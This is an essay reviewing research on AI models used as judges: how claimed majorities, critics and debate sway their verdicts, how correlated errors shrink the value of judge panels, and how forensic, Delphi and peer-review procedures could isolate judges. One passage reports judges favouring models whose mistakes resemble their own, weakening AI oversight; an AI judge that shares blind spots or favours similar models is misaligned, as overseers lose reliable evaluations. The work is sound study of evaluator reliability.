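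Two collections of tests made the method common. CoBBLEr (Koo and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 models for six cognitive biases and found signs of bias in about 40% of comparisons. CALM (Ye and colleagues, 2025) covers twelve biases and measures how often a judge's verdict stays the same after the change to its prompt. That measure has a flaw, because models sometimes change their verdicts even when given the same prompt again.

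In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) showed AI judges 439 pairs of answers and told them that a majority of 60, 70, 80 or 90% preferred the worse answer. Because judges sometimes change their verdicts even when the prompt stays the same, they also sent every original prompt twice and subtracted the changes that repetition alone produced. Claude Haiku 5.5, for instance, changed 12% of its verdicts after reading about the majority, but it also changed 9% when the same prompt was repeated.

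| Judge | Verdicts changed beyond chance, per 100 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15 | 11 to 18 |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 1 to 5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1 | 0 to 2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3 | 1 to 6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5 | 4 to 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 6 | 4 to 9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6 | 3 to 9 |

Lukassen and colleagues call a judge biased only if the whole interval lies above 5, which is true only of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Four of the five judges from 2026 still show a small effect that is unlikely to be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 5.5 dismissed the claim in one reply, writing that "popularity is not a measure of accuracy", but across all the prompts the claim changed about 6% of its verdicts.

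Some of these changes may have little to do with majorities. A sentence about one assistant's love of pasta changed 7% of Gemini's verdicts, slightly more than the majority claim did.

The claim had a much larger effect on several decision models, which return a probability for each option without writing anything. It changed 20 verdicts in 100 for Jev, 26 for Perplexity Decider and 27 for Clef. The last two are versions of Qwen3.8-27B, which changed only 6 as an ordinary judge. Lukassen and colleagues cannot tell whether the extra training, the form of the request or the missing explanation caused the difference. All eight decision models they tested followed a claimed majority of 90% more than one of 60%.

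### Judges that reason, and judges trained to resist

Models that write out their reasoning before answering seem to better resist a claim about what the majority thinks. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, used 500 pairs of answers to count how many correct verdicts became wrong after such a claim. The share was 8.8% for o4-mini, 15.1% for DeepSeek-R1 and 19.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all of which can reason at length. It ranged from 21.7% to 43.6% for four other general-purpose models. Four models trained specifically as judges did no better as a group, with shares from 18.6% to 40.8%.

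These figures include verdicts that would have changed on a second attempt anyway. JudgeLM, the worst of the specialised judges, was right on only 51% of the pairs before it saw any claim. A judge that guesses will get about half of its correct verdicts wrong on a second attempt, so JudgeLM's 40.8% is very little evidence of how majorities affect it.

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) offers a cleaner comparison because it tests one small model, Qwen3 4B, with its reasoning switched on and off. After a majority claim, the model kept 86.6% of its verdicts without reasoning and 91.8% with it. After an irrelevant sentence about an assistant who volunteers at an animal shelter, it kept 89.2% and 93.8%. The majority claim therefore changed more verdicts than the irrelevant sentence by only 2.6 percentage points without reasoning and 2.0 with it. Reasoning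 made this judge steadier in general, but I see little sign that it helped with majorities in particular.

Zhou and colleagues also trained judges to resist such cues. They gave Qwen2.5 7B pairs of answers in which an irrelevant cue, such as a claim of majority support or an invented citation, favoured the worse answer, and rewarded the model for choosing the better one. Training reduced the share of correct verdicts that the cues overturned from 26.9% to 10.8% across all twelve biases in their benchmark.

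However, the trained judge was right on 72.1% of ordinary pairs and on 77.4% of pairs with a misleading cue. A judge that ignored the cues should do about equally well on both. The pairs with cues were not easier, since the untrained model did worse on them. More likely, the judge learned to vote against whatever the cue favours. That works if the majority is always wrong, as it was in both the training and the test, but it would cause errors when the majority is right. Lukassen and colleagues warn about a similar problem in CALM, which places most of its cues on the worse answer, so a judge that penalises answers with a cue looks robust.

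### The same answer with six opinions beside it

In a real system of several models, a judge may see the whole discussion that led to an answer rather than only a percentage. This makes the discussion's effect hard to identify. If ratings fall after a misleading discussion, the answer may have got worse, or the judge may have reacted to the discussion itself.

Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, designed an experiment to separate the two. They took 500 questions each from TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects) and ARC-Challenge (school science). Four small open models answered each question in one to three sentences, then answered again after reading the views of six named, fictional people. All six people gave the correct answer, all six gave the same wrong one, or they split three against three. For example, all six might wrongly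 say that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis.

Judges then rated the second answer from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, once without seeing the six opinions (blind) and once with them in view (informed). The answer was the same both times, so any systematic difference in the ratings had to come from the judge. The four open models judged all three sets, while GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini judged only TruthfulQA.

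Judges use a five-point scale differently, so Guerra and colleagues did not compare raw averages. They fitted a statistical model in which a judge's tendency to give a high rating is

*a*(*q* − *b*) + *γd*.

*q* is the estimated quality of the answer, *b* is how severe the judge is, and *a* is how sharply it separates good answers from bad ones. The last term applies only to informed ratings. In it, *d* is 1 when all six people are right, 0 when they are split and −1 when all six are wrong. The sensitivity *γ* is positive for a judge that rates answers higher when shown correct opinions and lower when shown wrong ones, and negative for a judge that does the reverse.

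In this kind of model, adding *γ* multiplies the odds of reaching any given rating by e^*γ*. The table shows these factors for TruthfulQA.

| Judge | Sensitivity | Odds with six correct opinions | Odds with six wrong opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +0.637 | × 1.89 | × 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.008 | × 0.99 | × 1.01 |
| GPT-4o | −0.096 | × 0.91 | × 1.10 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.172 | × 0.84 | × 1.19 |
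| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.237 | × 0.79 | × 1.27 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.327 | × 0.72 | × 1.39 |

Take an answer that has a 50% chance of getting at least a 4 in blind rating. With Mistral as the judge, that chance rises to 65% beside six correct opinions and falls to 35% beside six wrong ones. With Gemma, it falls to 42% and rises to 58%. (The two GPT estimates come from separate fits, so their sizes are not strictly comparable with the others.)

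On the other two sets of questions, Mistral's sensitivity stayed positive, and Gemma's and Llama's stayed negative, though Gemma's was close to zero on MMLU-Pro. Qwen's became clearly positive. The signs also stayed the same when Guerra and colleagues removed every rating a judge had given a model from its own family.

Using Mistral as the judge would overstate the harm done by misleading colleagues, because Mistral also marks answers down for what appears alongside them. Using Gemma would understate the harm.

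### Why the sensitivity does not measure copying

The statistical model does not account for whether the answer under review agrees with the six people, so the number cannot show that Mistral is a follower or that the others are independent or contrary.

Suppose six people all make the same wrong claim, and a judge always follows them, adding a point to any answer that agrees with them and taking a point off any answer that doesn't. If 30 answers in 100 repeat the claim, the judge raises 30 ratings and lowers 70, for an average change of −0.4. If 70 answers repeat it, the average change is +0.4. The first result raises the sensitivity and the second lowers it, although the judge behaved the same way in both cases.

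A positive sensitivity could even come from the opposite habit, since a judge that recognises the six opinions as false might mark an answer down for echoing them. A negative sensitivity might come from contrast, as a mediocre answer may look better beside six false claims than beside six correct ones. GPT-4 similarly judged documents less relevant when they followed a run of highly relevant ones.

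Guerra and colleagues say that the number measures a judge's response to the opinions, not whether it follows them. Splitting the ratings by whether each answer agreed with the six people would largely settle whether the judge follows them. The formula also assumes that correct and wrong opinions have equal and opposite effects and that a split panel has none, which may not be true of every judge.

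These judges had a reason to use the opinions they were shown, since a judge that can't tell whether knuckle-cracking causes arthritis could sensibly treat six opinions as evidence. Without the benchmark's solution, they gave answers known to be correct a 4 or 5 only 73.3% of the time, compared with 97.5% when the prompt included the solution. Even in blind rating, the four open judges agreed little with each other, scoring 0.235 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

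### Colleagues who mislead and colleagues who correct

The first half of the experiment measured how the six opinions affected the models answering the questions. Guerra and colleagues used a separate language classifier to estimate how likely each answer was to endorse the wrong claim. On TruthfulQA, this likelihood averaged 14.2% when a model simply answered twice and 32.6% when all six people supported the claim. Giving one of the six a title such as "team leader" raised the figure from 25.5% to 39.7%.

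When all six people were right, false endorsement fell from 14.2% to 9.0%. Guerra and colleagues conclude that wrong opinions mislead more than correct ones help. This measure supports them, but a rate that starts at 14.2% has far more room to rise than to fall. They also used a second classifier, which estimates how truthful a TruthfulQA answer is overall. Its average score was 80.2% with no other opinions, 91.1% with six correct ones and 71.0% with six wrong ones. By that measure, correct opinions helped slightly more than wrong ones harmed.

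On the other two sets, correct opinions barely reduced false endorsement (14.3% to 13.7%, and 14.6% to 13.7%), while wrong ones more than doubled it. The models' answers did become more similar to the correct solution when all six people gave it, but the models could have copied those people's wording.

So other people's answers can correct errors as well as cause them. But the experiment cannot show that a model weighed anything, because the six people stated conclusions without arguments.

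### A judge and its critic

In a debate, the second opinion comes with reasons. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Many Minds*, compared two ways of combining several model judges:

- **Debate:** A judge scores two answers from 1 to 10 and explains itself. A critic reads this, looks for weaknesses and gives scores of its own. The judge then keeps or revises its verdict, for up to three rounds, and its last verdict counts.
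- **Meta-judging:** Several models judge the two answers separately. Another model, the meta-judge, reads their verdicts and either selects the best one or writes its own.

The researchers tested four models in various combinations on 919 pairs of answers from two benchmarks. They measured consistency, the share of verdicts that stayed the same when they changed something that shouldn't matter. In the bandwagon test, every model involved read a claim about what the majority thought.

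On MT-Bench questions, when R1-Distilled-Qwen 32B was both judge and critic, its consistency when faced with a claim about majority opinion fell from 0.728 before the debate to 0.687 after one round. After two more rounds it was 0.685. The judge's consistency fell further, to 0.642, with DeepSeek-V3 as the critic. With Llama 3.3 70B as the critic, it fell only to 0.721 and ended at 0.731.

The next table gives the average fall over all combinations, in percentage points, with 95% intervals. It compares meta-judges with the same model judging alone.

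| What changed in the prompt | Fall after one round of debate | Fall with a meta-judge |
|---|---|---|
| Claim about a majority | 4.4 (2.9 to 6.0) | 2.6 (1.9 to 3.4) |
| Answers in the opposite order | 9.4 (7.1 to 11.7) | −0.1 (−0.9 to 0.6) |
| One answer padded with extra words | 8.4 (7.2 to 9.6) | 1.1 (0.3 to 2.0) |
| Instruction to reason first | 11.1 (8.9 to 13.3) | 2.0 (1.4 to 2.6) |

Meta-judging held up better, but its advantage is smallest for the majority claim, where the two intervals overlap. GPT-4o-mini was more consistent on MT-Bench when it read all four models' verdicts before writing its own (0.777) than when it judged alone (0.746). Llama and DeepSeek-V3 became less consistent. The separate judges could not copy each other, but each had read the same claim, so their verdicts could all lean the same way before the meta-judge saw them.

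### More bias, or only more noise

Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias, but their design can't distinguish this from the possibility that another turn of conversation makes verdicts less stable whatever the prompt contains. They told the critic to look for faults and encouraged it to reach a different verdict. Such a critic will sometimes change a judge's verdict in the run with the majority claim or in the run without it, and either change lowers consistency.

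It would not have to happen often. Suppose there are only two possible verdicts, and the debate reverses each one with probability *f*, regardless of any claim about a majority. If two runs agree with probability *c* before the debate, then afterwards they agree with probability

*c* − 2*f*(1 − *f*)(2*c* − 1).

With *c* = 0.728, *f* must be about 0.047 to give the fall to 0.687. A critic that overturned one verdict in 21 at random would produce the whole drop without making the judge any more responsive to majorities.

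The last row of the table suggests the same thing. Consistency fell most in that test, even though an instruction to reason first gives a debate no favoured answer to move toward. Stronger bias may well explain part of the drop in the other rows. To find out how much, researchers would need to run each debate twice without the claim, as Lukassen and colleagues did with single judges, and count how many of the additional changes favour the answer that the majority supposedly prefers.

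The effect of debate depends heavily on the critic. In a further experiment, Ma and colleagues used a critic model altered so that the order of the two answers could not affect it. With this critic, GPT-4o-mini's consistency when the answers were swapped rose over three rounds to 0.831, compared with 0.793 when it judged alone and 0.648 when it debated a copy of itself. However, a judge that always adopted this critic's view would also look consistent, even if the critic was wrong. Adding the same model's verdicts to those a meta-judge read made little difference, and meta-judges selected them less often than chance would predict.

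### Persuasion and giving way

There is still a good case for letting model judges talk to each other. In 2024, Du and colleagues found that models could reason better and get more facts right when they debated a question. Judges often lack a fact that would settle the matter. In the experiment with known answers, giving judges the solution widened the gap between their average ratings of correct and wrong answers from 1.59 to 3.30 points. A better-informed judge could supply such a fact. Discussion among human raters also helped most when one rater could point to a line that another had misread.

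The trouble is that a critic whose job is to object will object to right verdicts as well as wrong ones. A judge gains accuracy only if it can tell the difference. Suppose it is right with probability *p*, gives up a wrong verdict with probability *u* and gives up a right one with probability *v*. With two possible verdicts, debate makes it more accurate only when

*u* / *v* > *p* / (1 − *p*).

If an AI judge starts out right 80% of the time, changing its verdicts improves its accuracy only if it is more than four times as likely to abandon a wrong verdict as a right one. If it reversed a tenth of its verdicts at random, it would lose eight right ones in every 100 and gain two, so its accuracy would fall from 80% to 74%. The more accurate a judge is to begin with, the more accuracy it loses when a critic sways it equally on right and wrong verdicts.

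The text of a debate is poor evidence of why the judge changed its scores. In one example from Ma and colleagues, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave two short computer programs an 8 and a 4. The critic responded that the judge had overlooked a problem with capital letters, and gave them a 7 and a 3. The judge then agreed about the capitals and changed its scores to 7 and 3. The argument may have led to the change, or the judge may have copied the critic's scores and repeated the argument as a justification.

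Experimenters could test whether a critic's scores or its reasons change a judge's verdict by giving the judge each without the other. If the reasons are responsible, they should change the verdict about as often on their own as the full criticism does, and the scores alone should change it much less often. On questions with known answers, experimenters could also have the critic argue for the right answer in half the cases and for the wrong one in the other half, with equal fluency. A judge that responds to good reasons would move toward the right answer more often than toward the wrong one, while a judge that yields to confident criticism would move about as often in either direction.

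## Nine isolated AI judges that made the same mistakes

The nine models on Kohli's panel could not give way to a critic or to one another, because each answered in a separate request without seeing criticism or another model's verdict. They came from seven companies, but they still made many of the same mistakes.

Their task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli used 1,000 items from each of three datasets, MNLI, SNLI and AlphaNLI. In AlphaNLI, the judge instead picks the better of two explanations for what happened between two events. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli treated their most common label as the right answer.

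### How well nine independent judges would do

Condorcet's jury theorem gives a standard for such a panel. If n independent voters choose between two options and each is right with probability p, the majority is right, for odd n, with probability

Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick which k voters are right. When p is above one half, this rises toward certainty because the share of correct votes settles near p as n grows. With p = 0.7, the majority is right 90% of the time with nine voters and 98% with 25.

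Kohli used a simulation to estimate what nine independent judges would achieve. It drew each judge's vote at random, based on how often that judge confused one label with another on items that divided people to a similar degree. On MNLI, the simulated panel was right on about 94% of items and the real one on 72.0%. (The formula gives only about 87% for nine judges as accurate as these. But with three labels the wrong votes can split, so the right label can win with fewer than five votes.)

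The best single judge, Qwen3-32B, was right on 71.8%, so the other eight added almost nothing. On SNLI and AlphaNLI, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. This comparison is slightly unfair to the panel, because an organiser can't tell which judge is best without some trusted answers. The panel did beat its average member, which was right on about 67.5% of MNLI items.

The average correlation between two judges' errors on MNLI was 0.391. Put into the formula for the effective number of raters, this gives

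n = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

The number cannot exceed 1 / 0.391, so even infinitely many similar judges would be worth less than 2.6 independent ones. Five of the nine were worth 1.96 on average. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the figure for all nine together to 1.94.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one. On 29 of the 51, they all chose the same wrong label. But the 51 items account for only 5 of the panel's 28 points of error. On the other items the panel got wrong, at least one judge chose the right label but was outvoted.

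Weighting the judges' votes differently barely helped, though in principle it could have corrected some of those items. Giving more accurate judges more weight raised accuracy from 72.0% to 72.2%. A method that estimates each judge's reliability from the votes alone lowered it to 70.7%. Across the three datasets and RewardBench, a test in which judges pick the better of two answers, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. Weights that also used the correlations between judges closed 21% of it on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI.

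### Herding without contact

The judges could not have followed each other's votes because they never saw them, though Kohli calls this pattern herding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) attributes shared errors like these to common causes, such as the same misleading evidence or the same way of thinking about a problem.

For language models, overlapping training data could be such a cause. If much of that text pairs negative words with contradiction, several models could learn the same shortcut and apply it in separate requests. Kohli's judges did lean toward "contradiction", which was their wrong answer on about half of the 51 items but the right label for only 16.5% of all items. The table of votes would look the same if one judge had taken that shortcut and the other eight had copied its verdict.

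Common causes of error also limit how accurate a larger panel can be. Suppose 80% of items are straightforward and each judge gets 75% of those right, while the other 20% are misleading and each judge gets only 30% of those right. One judge is then right 66% of the time, and the majority vote of nine isolated judges is right 78% of the time. Accuracy levels off at about 80% as more judges are added, because a larger panel's majority is more likely to be wrong on the misleading items.

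Comparing blind and informed runs of the same panel would show how much of the error correlation comes from common causes and how much from copying. If the correlation were 0.39 in the blind run and 0.60 in the informed one, the effective number of raters would fall from 2.18 to 1.55. Common causes would then account for the loss of almost seven of the nine raters, and copying for a further loss of about 0.6. A second blind run would show how much the correlation varies by chance.

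Kohli tested the judges only in isolation. *SLMJury* (2026) covers small models judging both separately and together. Qwen3 4B was right 87.8% of the time alone and 87.0% after a debate, and the best debate between different models scored 3.3 points below its strongest member. But a debate also changes the task and adds arguments, so exposure to other verdicts may not fully explain these drops.

### Shared errors or shared readings

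Many of these items have no obvious answer. Of the 51 that all nine judges got wrong, 36 came from the third of items that divided people most, and on 22, no label had the support of half the annotators. On average, 35% of the annotators chose the panel's "wrong" answer. Some of these errors may be reasonable minority readings.

But ambiguity is not the main explanation. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent ones.

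Kohli also estimated that ten human annotators would be equivalent to 5.8, 4.8 and 4.0 independent raters on the three datasets. Kohli simulated these panels by drawing ten labels at random from each item's hundred, which removes any habits that particular annotators share. The human majority also defined the right answer, which favours the humans.

Still, it is fairer to compare the AI judges with the human figures than with nine. The simulated annotators were linked only in that some items divide people more than others, and that alone reduced ten raters to the equivalent of between four and six independent ones. By the same formula, nine such annotators would count as 3.9 to 5.5. The AI judges, at 2.2 to 2.5, fall well short of that, but by less than they fall short of nine.

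*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) compares the spread of votes from 32 mostly newer models with the spread of human labels on items from the same datasets, so it doesn't have to name one right answer for each item. The models came about as close to the human spread as 2.3 randomly drawn human labels per item on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. Allowing for human disagreement therefore makes the panel look somewhat better, but it is still worth far fewer than 32 people.

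A more basic objection is that any group of judges will seem correlated if some questions are harder than others. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed 72 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. The models' errors seemed strongly correlated when the baseline accounted only for each model's ability. When it also accounted for each question's difficulty, most of the correlation disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative.

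However, Jo and colleagues estimated difficulty from the same models' mistakes, so a blind spot that every model shares would count as a hard question. They show this problem with OpenAI's models, which seemed unrelated when analysed alone. The correlation emerged only as more varied models were added.

Kohli avoided the circularity by measuring difficulty by human disagreement. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items that divided people to a similar degree, the average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.06. Difficulty measured this way therefore leaves most of the correlation unexplained, although an item can be hard for models in ways that people don't notice. The panel's majority is wrong on these items under either explanation, but the explanation affects the choice of remedy, since a different kind of judge might correct a blind spot but not settle a question that has no clear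 answer.

### Other panels

Other studies have found similarly small effective numbers. In *SynthAVE* (2026), the judges were 21 combinations of model and prompt that checked product data for online shops. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) covers models that forecast answers to questions. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* compares small open models with leading commercial ones on RewardBench.

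| Panel | Average error correlation | Effective number of raters |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli: 9 models, MNLI | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Li and colleagues: 32 models, three datasets | 0.43 to 0.49 (implied) | 2.0 to 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*: 21 combinations | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*: 10 copies of one model | 0.68 | 1.4 |
| The same, 10 different models (projected) | 0.40 | 2.2 |
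| *Agreement Overstates Evidence*: 5 small open models, 2 prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| The same, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

A panel of accurate judges can still have a low number in the last column. The three commercial models in the last row were each right on 91% to 93% of items, far more often than the small open models, but they tended to make their few mistakes on the same items.

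High correlations between judges' scores are less of a concern than high correlations between their errors. In *Agents-as-Peers*, Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) had 12 models score each other's answers without seeing who wrote them. The judges' scores had an average correlation of 0.609. On a test with known answers, the models that received higher average scores were more accurate (a correlation of 0.904), so much of the agreement probably reflected real differences in the quality of the answers.

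Counting every vote as separate evidence can be misleading. In an example from *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, ten judges voted on each item in samples of 100. In 28% of the samples from one category, a test that treated all 1,000 votes as independent found a significant difference, but a test that counted each item only once did not.

The problem may grow as models improve. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Choosing randomly among the wrong options would produce a match 33% of the time, but that baseline is too low because some wrong options are more plausible. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for shared developers.

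*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend. It also found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. A panel of similar judges could therefore share a bias toward models like themselves, as well as make the same individual errors.

### Choosing judges that fail differently

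The evidence is mixed on whether picking judges from different companies reduces shared errors. In *SynthAVE*, the error correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, and the panel beat every individual judge. On Kohli's panel, the two correlations differed by only about 0.05, and the most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60), came from different companies. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a large Qwen model shared more errors with a Gemma judge than with a smaller Qwen model.

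Mixing strong and weak judges makes errors more varied, but the weak judges also make more of them. When *Agreement Overstates Evidence* added five small open models to six commercial ones, the effective number of independent judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8 and majority accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. Yet the three commercial models in the table, equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges, reached 93.3% on their own. On a second dataset, on safety, however, the mixed panel was the most accurate of those tested.

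Adding a second judge is often worthwhile, but adding many more may not be. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), average bias fell with each extra judge, and it fell most when the second was added. The gain over the best single judge is usually small. The best three-judge panel in *SLMJury* beat the best single judge by only 0.06 points, and Rao and Callison-Burch found no clear gain from taking the median of several judges on any of seven sets of items. They also found that on 82 of 83 items where the decision model Jev was confidently wrong, the median of three ordinary language models was the same wrong answer.

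An organiser who has trusted answers can instead choose judges by their actual errors. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate of their 32 judges and tried replacing one or two. The best replacements swapped judges ranked in the top six for judges ranked 15th or lower, which raised a measure of diversity by 25% to 56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. But they searched thousands of panels and measured the gains on the same items they used for the search, so some of the improvement may be luck. A fair test would choose the panel using one set of items with trusted answers and measure its accuracy on another.

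## Procedures that make raters commit before they see other judgements

Kohli could isolate nine AI judges simply by sending separate requests. Isolation is harder in a crime laboratory or on a review committee, where raters need a lot of information, some of which comes with a colleague's verdict, and often have good reasons to talk to each other. Forensic scientists, forecasters and conference organisers have each developed a procedure that lets raters learn of other judgements only after recording their own.

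### The crime-scene sample before the suspect

After the Madrid train bombings, senior FBI examiners wrongly declared with "100%" certainty that a fingerprint from the scene belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) describes what other information the examiners had. A database search had picked out Mayfield's prints as similar, and the examiners compared them side by side with the print from the scene instead of analysing that print first. They also knew that Mayfield was on an FBI watch list. The colleagues who verified the match knew that the first examiner had already declared one.

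Krane, Ford and colleagues (2008), in *Sequential Unmasking*, proposed a remedy for DNA analysis, where a sample may be incomplete or mix DNA from several people. An analyst who already knows the suspect's profile may read it into an ambiguous sample. Their procedure reveals information in stages:

1. A case manager, who knows the whole case, decides what to test and keeps irrelevant information from the analyst.
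2. The analyst interprets the crime-scene sample alone, and writes down which genetic variants would include or exclude a person.
3. The analyst sees the profile of anyone whose DNA should be there, such as the victim, and works out what remains.
4. The laboratory calculates how common matching profiles are in the population.
5. Only then does the analyst see the suspect's profile.

This version let analysts change their first interpretation freely, as long as they documented the changes. In *Context Management Toolbox*, Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015) objected that documenting a biased change only makes it visible. Their stricter version, linear sequential unmasking, also has examiners record how confident they are before they see the suspect's sample. Examiners can then revise a tentative judgement fairly easily, but changing a confident one might require a blind review by another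 examiner, or the laboratory might forbid it. Other options are to cap the number of changes or to allow additions but no deletions.

A later extension covers work that involves no matching, such as autopsies. It orders information by its power to bias the examiner, its objectivity and its relevance. Quigley-McBride and colleagues turned these criteria into a worksheet with ratings from 1 to 5. They suggest rating another examiner's verdict on the same material 4 for biasing power and 5 for irrelevance, so someone verifying a match should never see it.

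A database's ranking of possible matches is harder to handle, because examiners may need it. Quigley-McBride and colleagues suggest that a second analyst run the search and shuffle the candidates. The examiner would then compare them and record a decision before seeing the ranking, and would have to justify any later change.

Leaked verdicts can also mislead whoever combines the evidence. Dror (2025) points out in *Biased and Biasing* that if a DNA examiner knows an eyewitness has identified the suspect, the court may count the eyewitness's evidence twice. Suppose guilt and innocence start out equally likely, the eyewitness's evidence favours guilt by 4 to 1, and the DNA is uninformative. The probability of guilt should be 80%. If the eyewitness's view sways the examiner to report 4 to 1 as well, a court that multiplies the two gets 16 to 1, or 94%.

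The evidence that this bias exists is much stronger than the evidence that sequential unmasking cures it. In a reply to the 2008 letter, Jeffrey Wells wrote that nobody knew how often such bias affected DNA analysis, and that nobody would know whether the new procedure had helped. Another critic, Brent Ostrum, found that several of the studies Krane and colleagues had cited tested only students. Two tested practising fingerprint experts, but one included only five and the other six, and the bias mostly moved these experts away from declaring a match. Research on the bias has since grown, and *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review that found confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines.

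The order of information made little difference in at least one experiment. Participants in *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making* were asked to determine the manner of death in cases with a single gunshot wound. Even those who began with the autopsy findings later changed their conclusions to fit the other information. That may have been reasonable, since an autopsy often can't establish the manner of death in such cases. The researchers suggest that order matters least when the physical evidence is either very weak or very clear.

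### Delphi's anonymous rounds

The Delphi method grew out of work at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, where Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer began using repeated questionnaires with controlled feedback in 1953. They wanted to combine experts' opinions without letting the most talkative person dominate or pressing anyone to conform. They described the work in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (1963).

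Each expert first answers a questionnaire alone. The organiser then sends everyone the median and the range containing the middle half of the answers, without names, and the experts answer again. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a four-questionnaire version in which the organiser invites anyone outside that range to defend or reconsider their answer. The median of the last round becomes the group's answer, so the experts don't have to reach a consensus.

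Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, tested the Delphi procedure on students with factual questions, such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965. In one experiment, two groups of five answered some questions by questionnaire and others by discussion. The questionnaire was more accurate on 13 questions and discussion on seven, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 26% of the time. The two methods also differed in several ways, including anonymity, the extra rounds and the use of a median, so even a clearer result wouldn't have shown which difference was responsible.

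In a second experiment, 23 students answered 20 questions alone, saw the group's median and range, and answered again. The new median was more accurate on eight questions, less accurate on four and unchanged on the rest. The students then discussed the questions in groups of two or three, which improved the median on nine questions and worsened it on eight. Dalkey concludes from these and similar experiments that group estimates get worse more often than not after discussion, though these figures alone suggest only that discussion added very little.

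Across 287 questions, second-round medians were only slightly more accurate than first-round ones. Much of Delphi's value may therefore come from taking the median of separate estimates collected before any feedback.

The feedback does make experts agree more. In *Experiments in Group Prediction* (1968), Dalkey reports that the spread of answers usually narrows with every round. The first round is therefore the best place to see how uncertain the group is. Questions with a wider spread in that round had larger errors on average, although the spread predicted the error on any single question only weakly (a correlation of 0.26).

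### Review sites that hide other reviews

Academic conferences usually collect reviews through a website, which can automatically control when reviewers see each other's reviews. An early system called CRP made reviewers finalise a review before they could see the others, and then locked it. Its successor, HotCRP, first written in 2006, dropped the lock. Kohler's *Hot Crap!* explains that reviewers had to ask the chair to fix even a typing error, and couldn't sharpen their arguments after reading a colleague's objection. HotCRP hides other reviews until reviewers have entered their own, then allows any edits.

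Microsoft's conference software has an optional setting that makes reviewers submit their own review before they can read others' reviews or discussion posts. The review site OpenReview lets organisers add a later stage for revising reviews. According to *How to enable the Review Revision Stage*, the form can include a separate final rating and a justification for the change, so the original rating can be kept.

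If a system allows unlimited edits and keeps only the latest version, a reviewer could enter a placeholder, read the other reviews and then write a real one. Kohler doubts that many busy reviewers would rewrite their reviews, and thinks those who wanted to cheat would find another way. That may be right, but saving the first version takes almost no effort and would expose a placeholder.

Hiding reviews reliably is also hard. HotCRP's rule for whether a user may see a paper's reviews took about 20 lines of code, because it depended on the user's role, conflicts of interest, deadlines and unfinished work. Kohler admits to a "humbling number" of bugs that exposed information about papers to the wrong people.

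The evidence that hiding reviews improves decisions is indirect, such as the absence of a first-speaker effect in the trial by Stelmakh and colleagues.

### The same order for AI judges

For AI judges, software can do the case manager's job. It decides what goes into each request, and can keep the stages apart:

| Stage | What each judge receives | What the software saves |
|---|---|---|
| First score | The task, the answer, the scoring guide and any necessary source material | The score, the reasons and the exact prompt |
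| Lock | Nothing | All first scores, where no judge can read or change them |
| Discussion, if needed | The other judges' reasons, and perhaps their scores, without names | The revised score and the reason for the change, beside the first score |

The first prompt should leave out earlier scores and verdicts, attempt numbers, notes that the answer is a revision, and claims about what most people think. Removing these works better than telling the judge to ignore them. Each item also needs a new conversation.

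Shared memory is easier to overlook. Several AI agents may be able to read the same notes, files or database of past results, and a judge with a search tool could find an earlier score even if its prompt contains none. A file name such as "draft 3, rejected" reveals a verdict, and so does a list sorted by score. It is safest to give the judge access only to the material it needs for that item.

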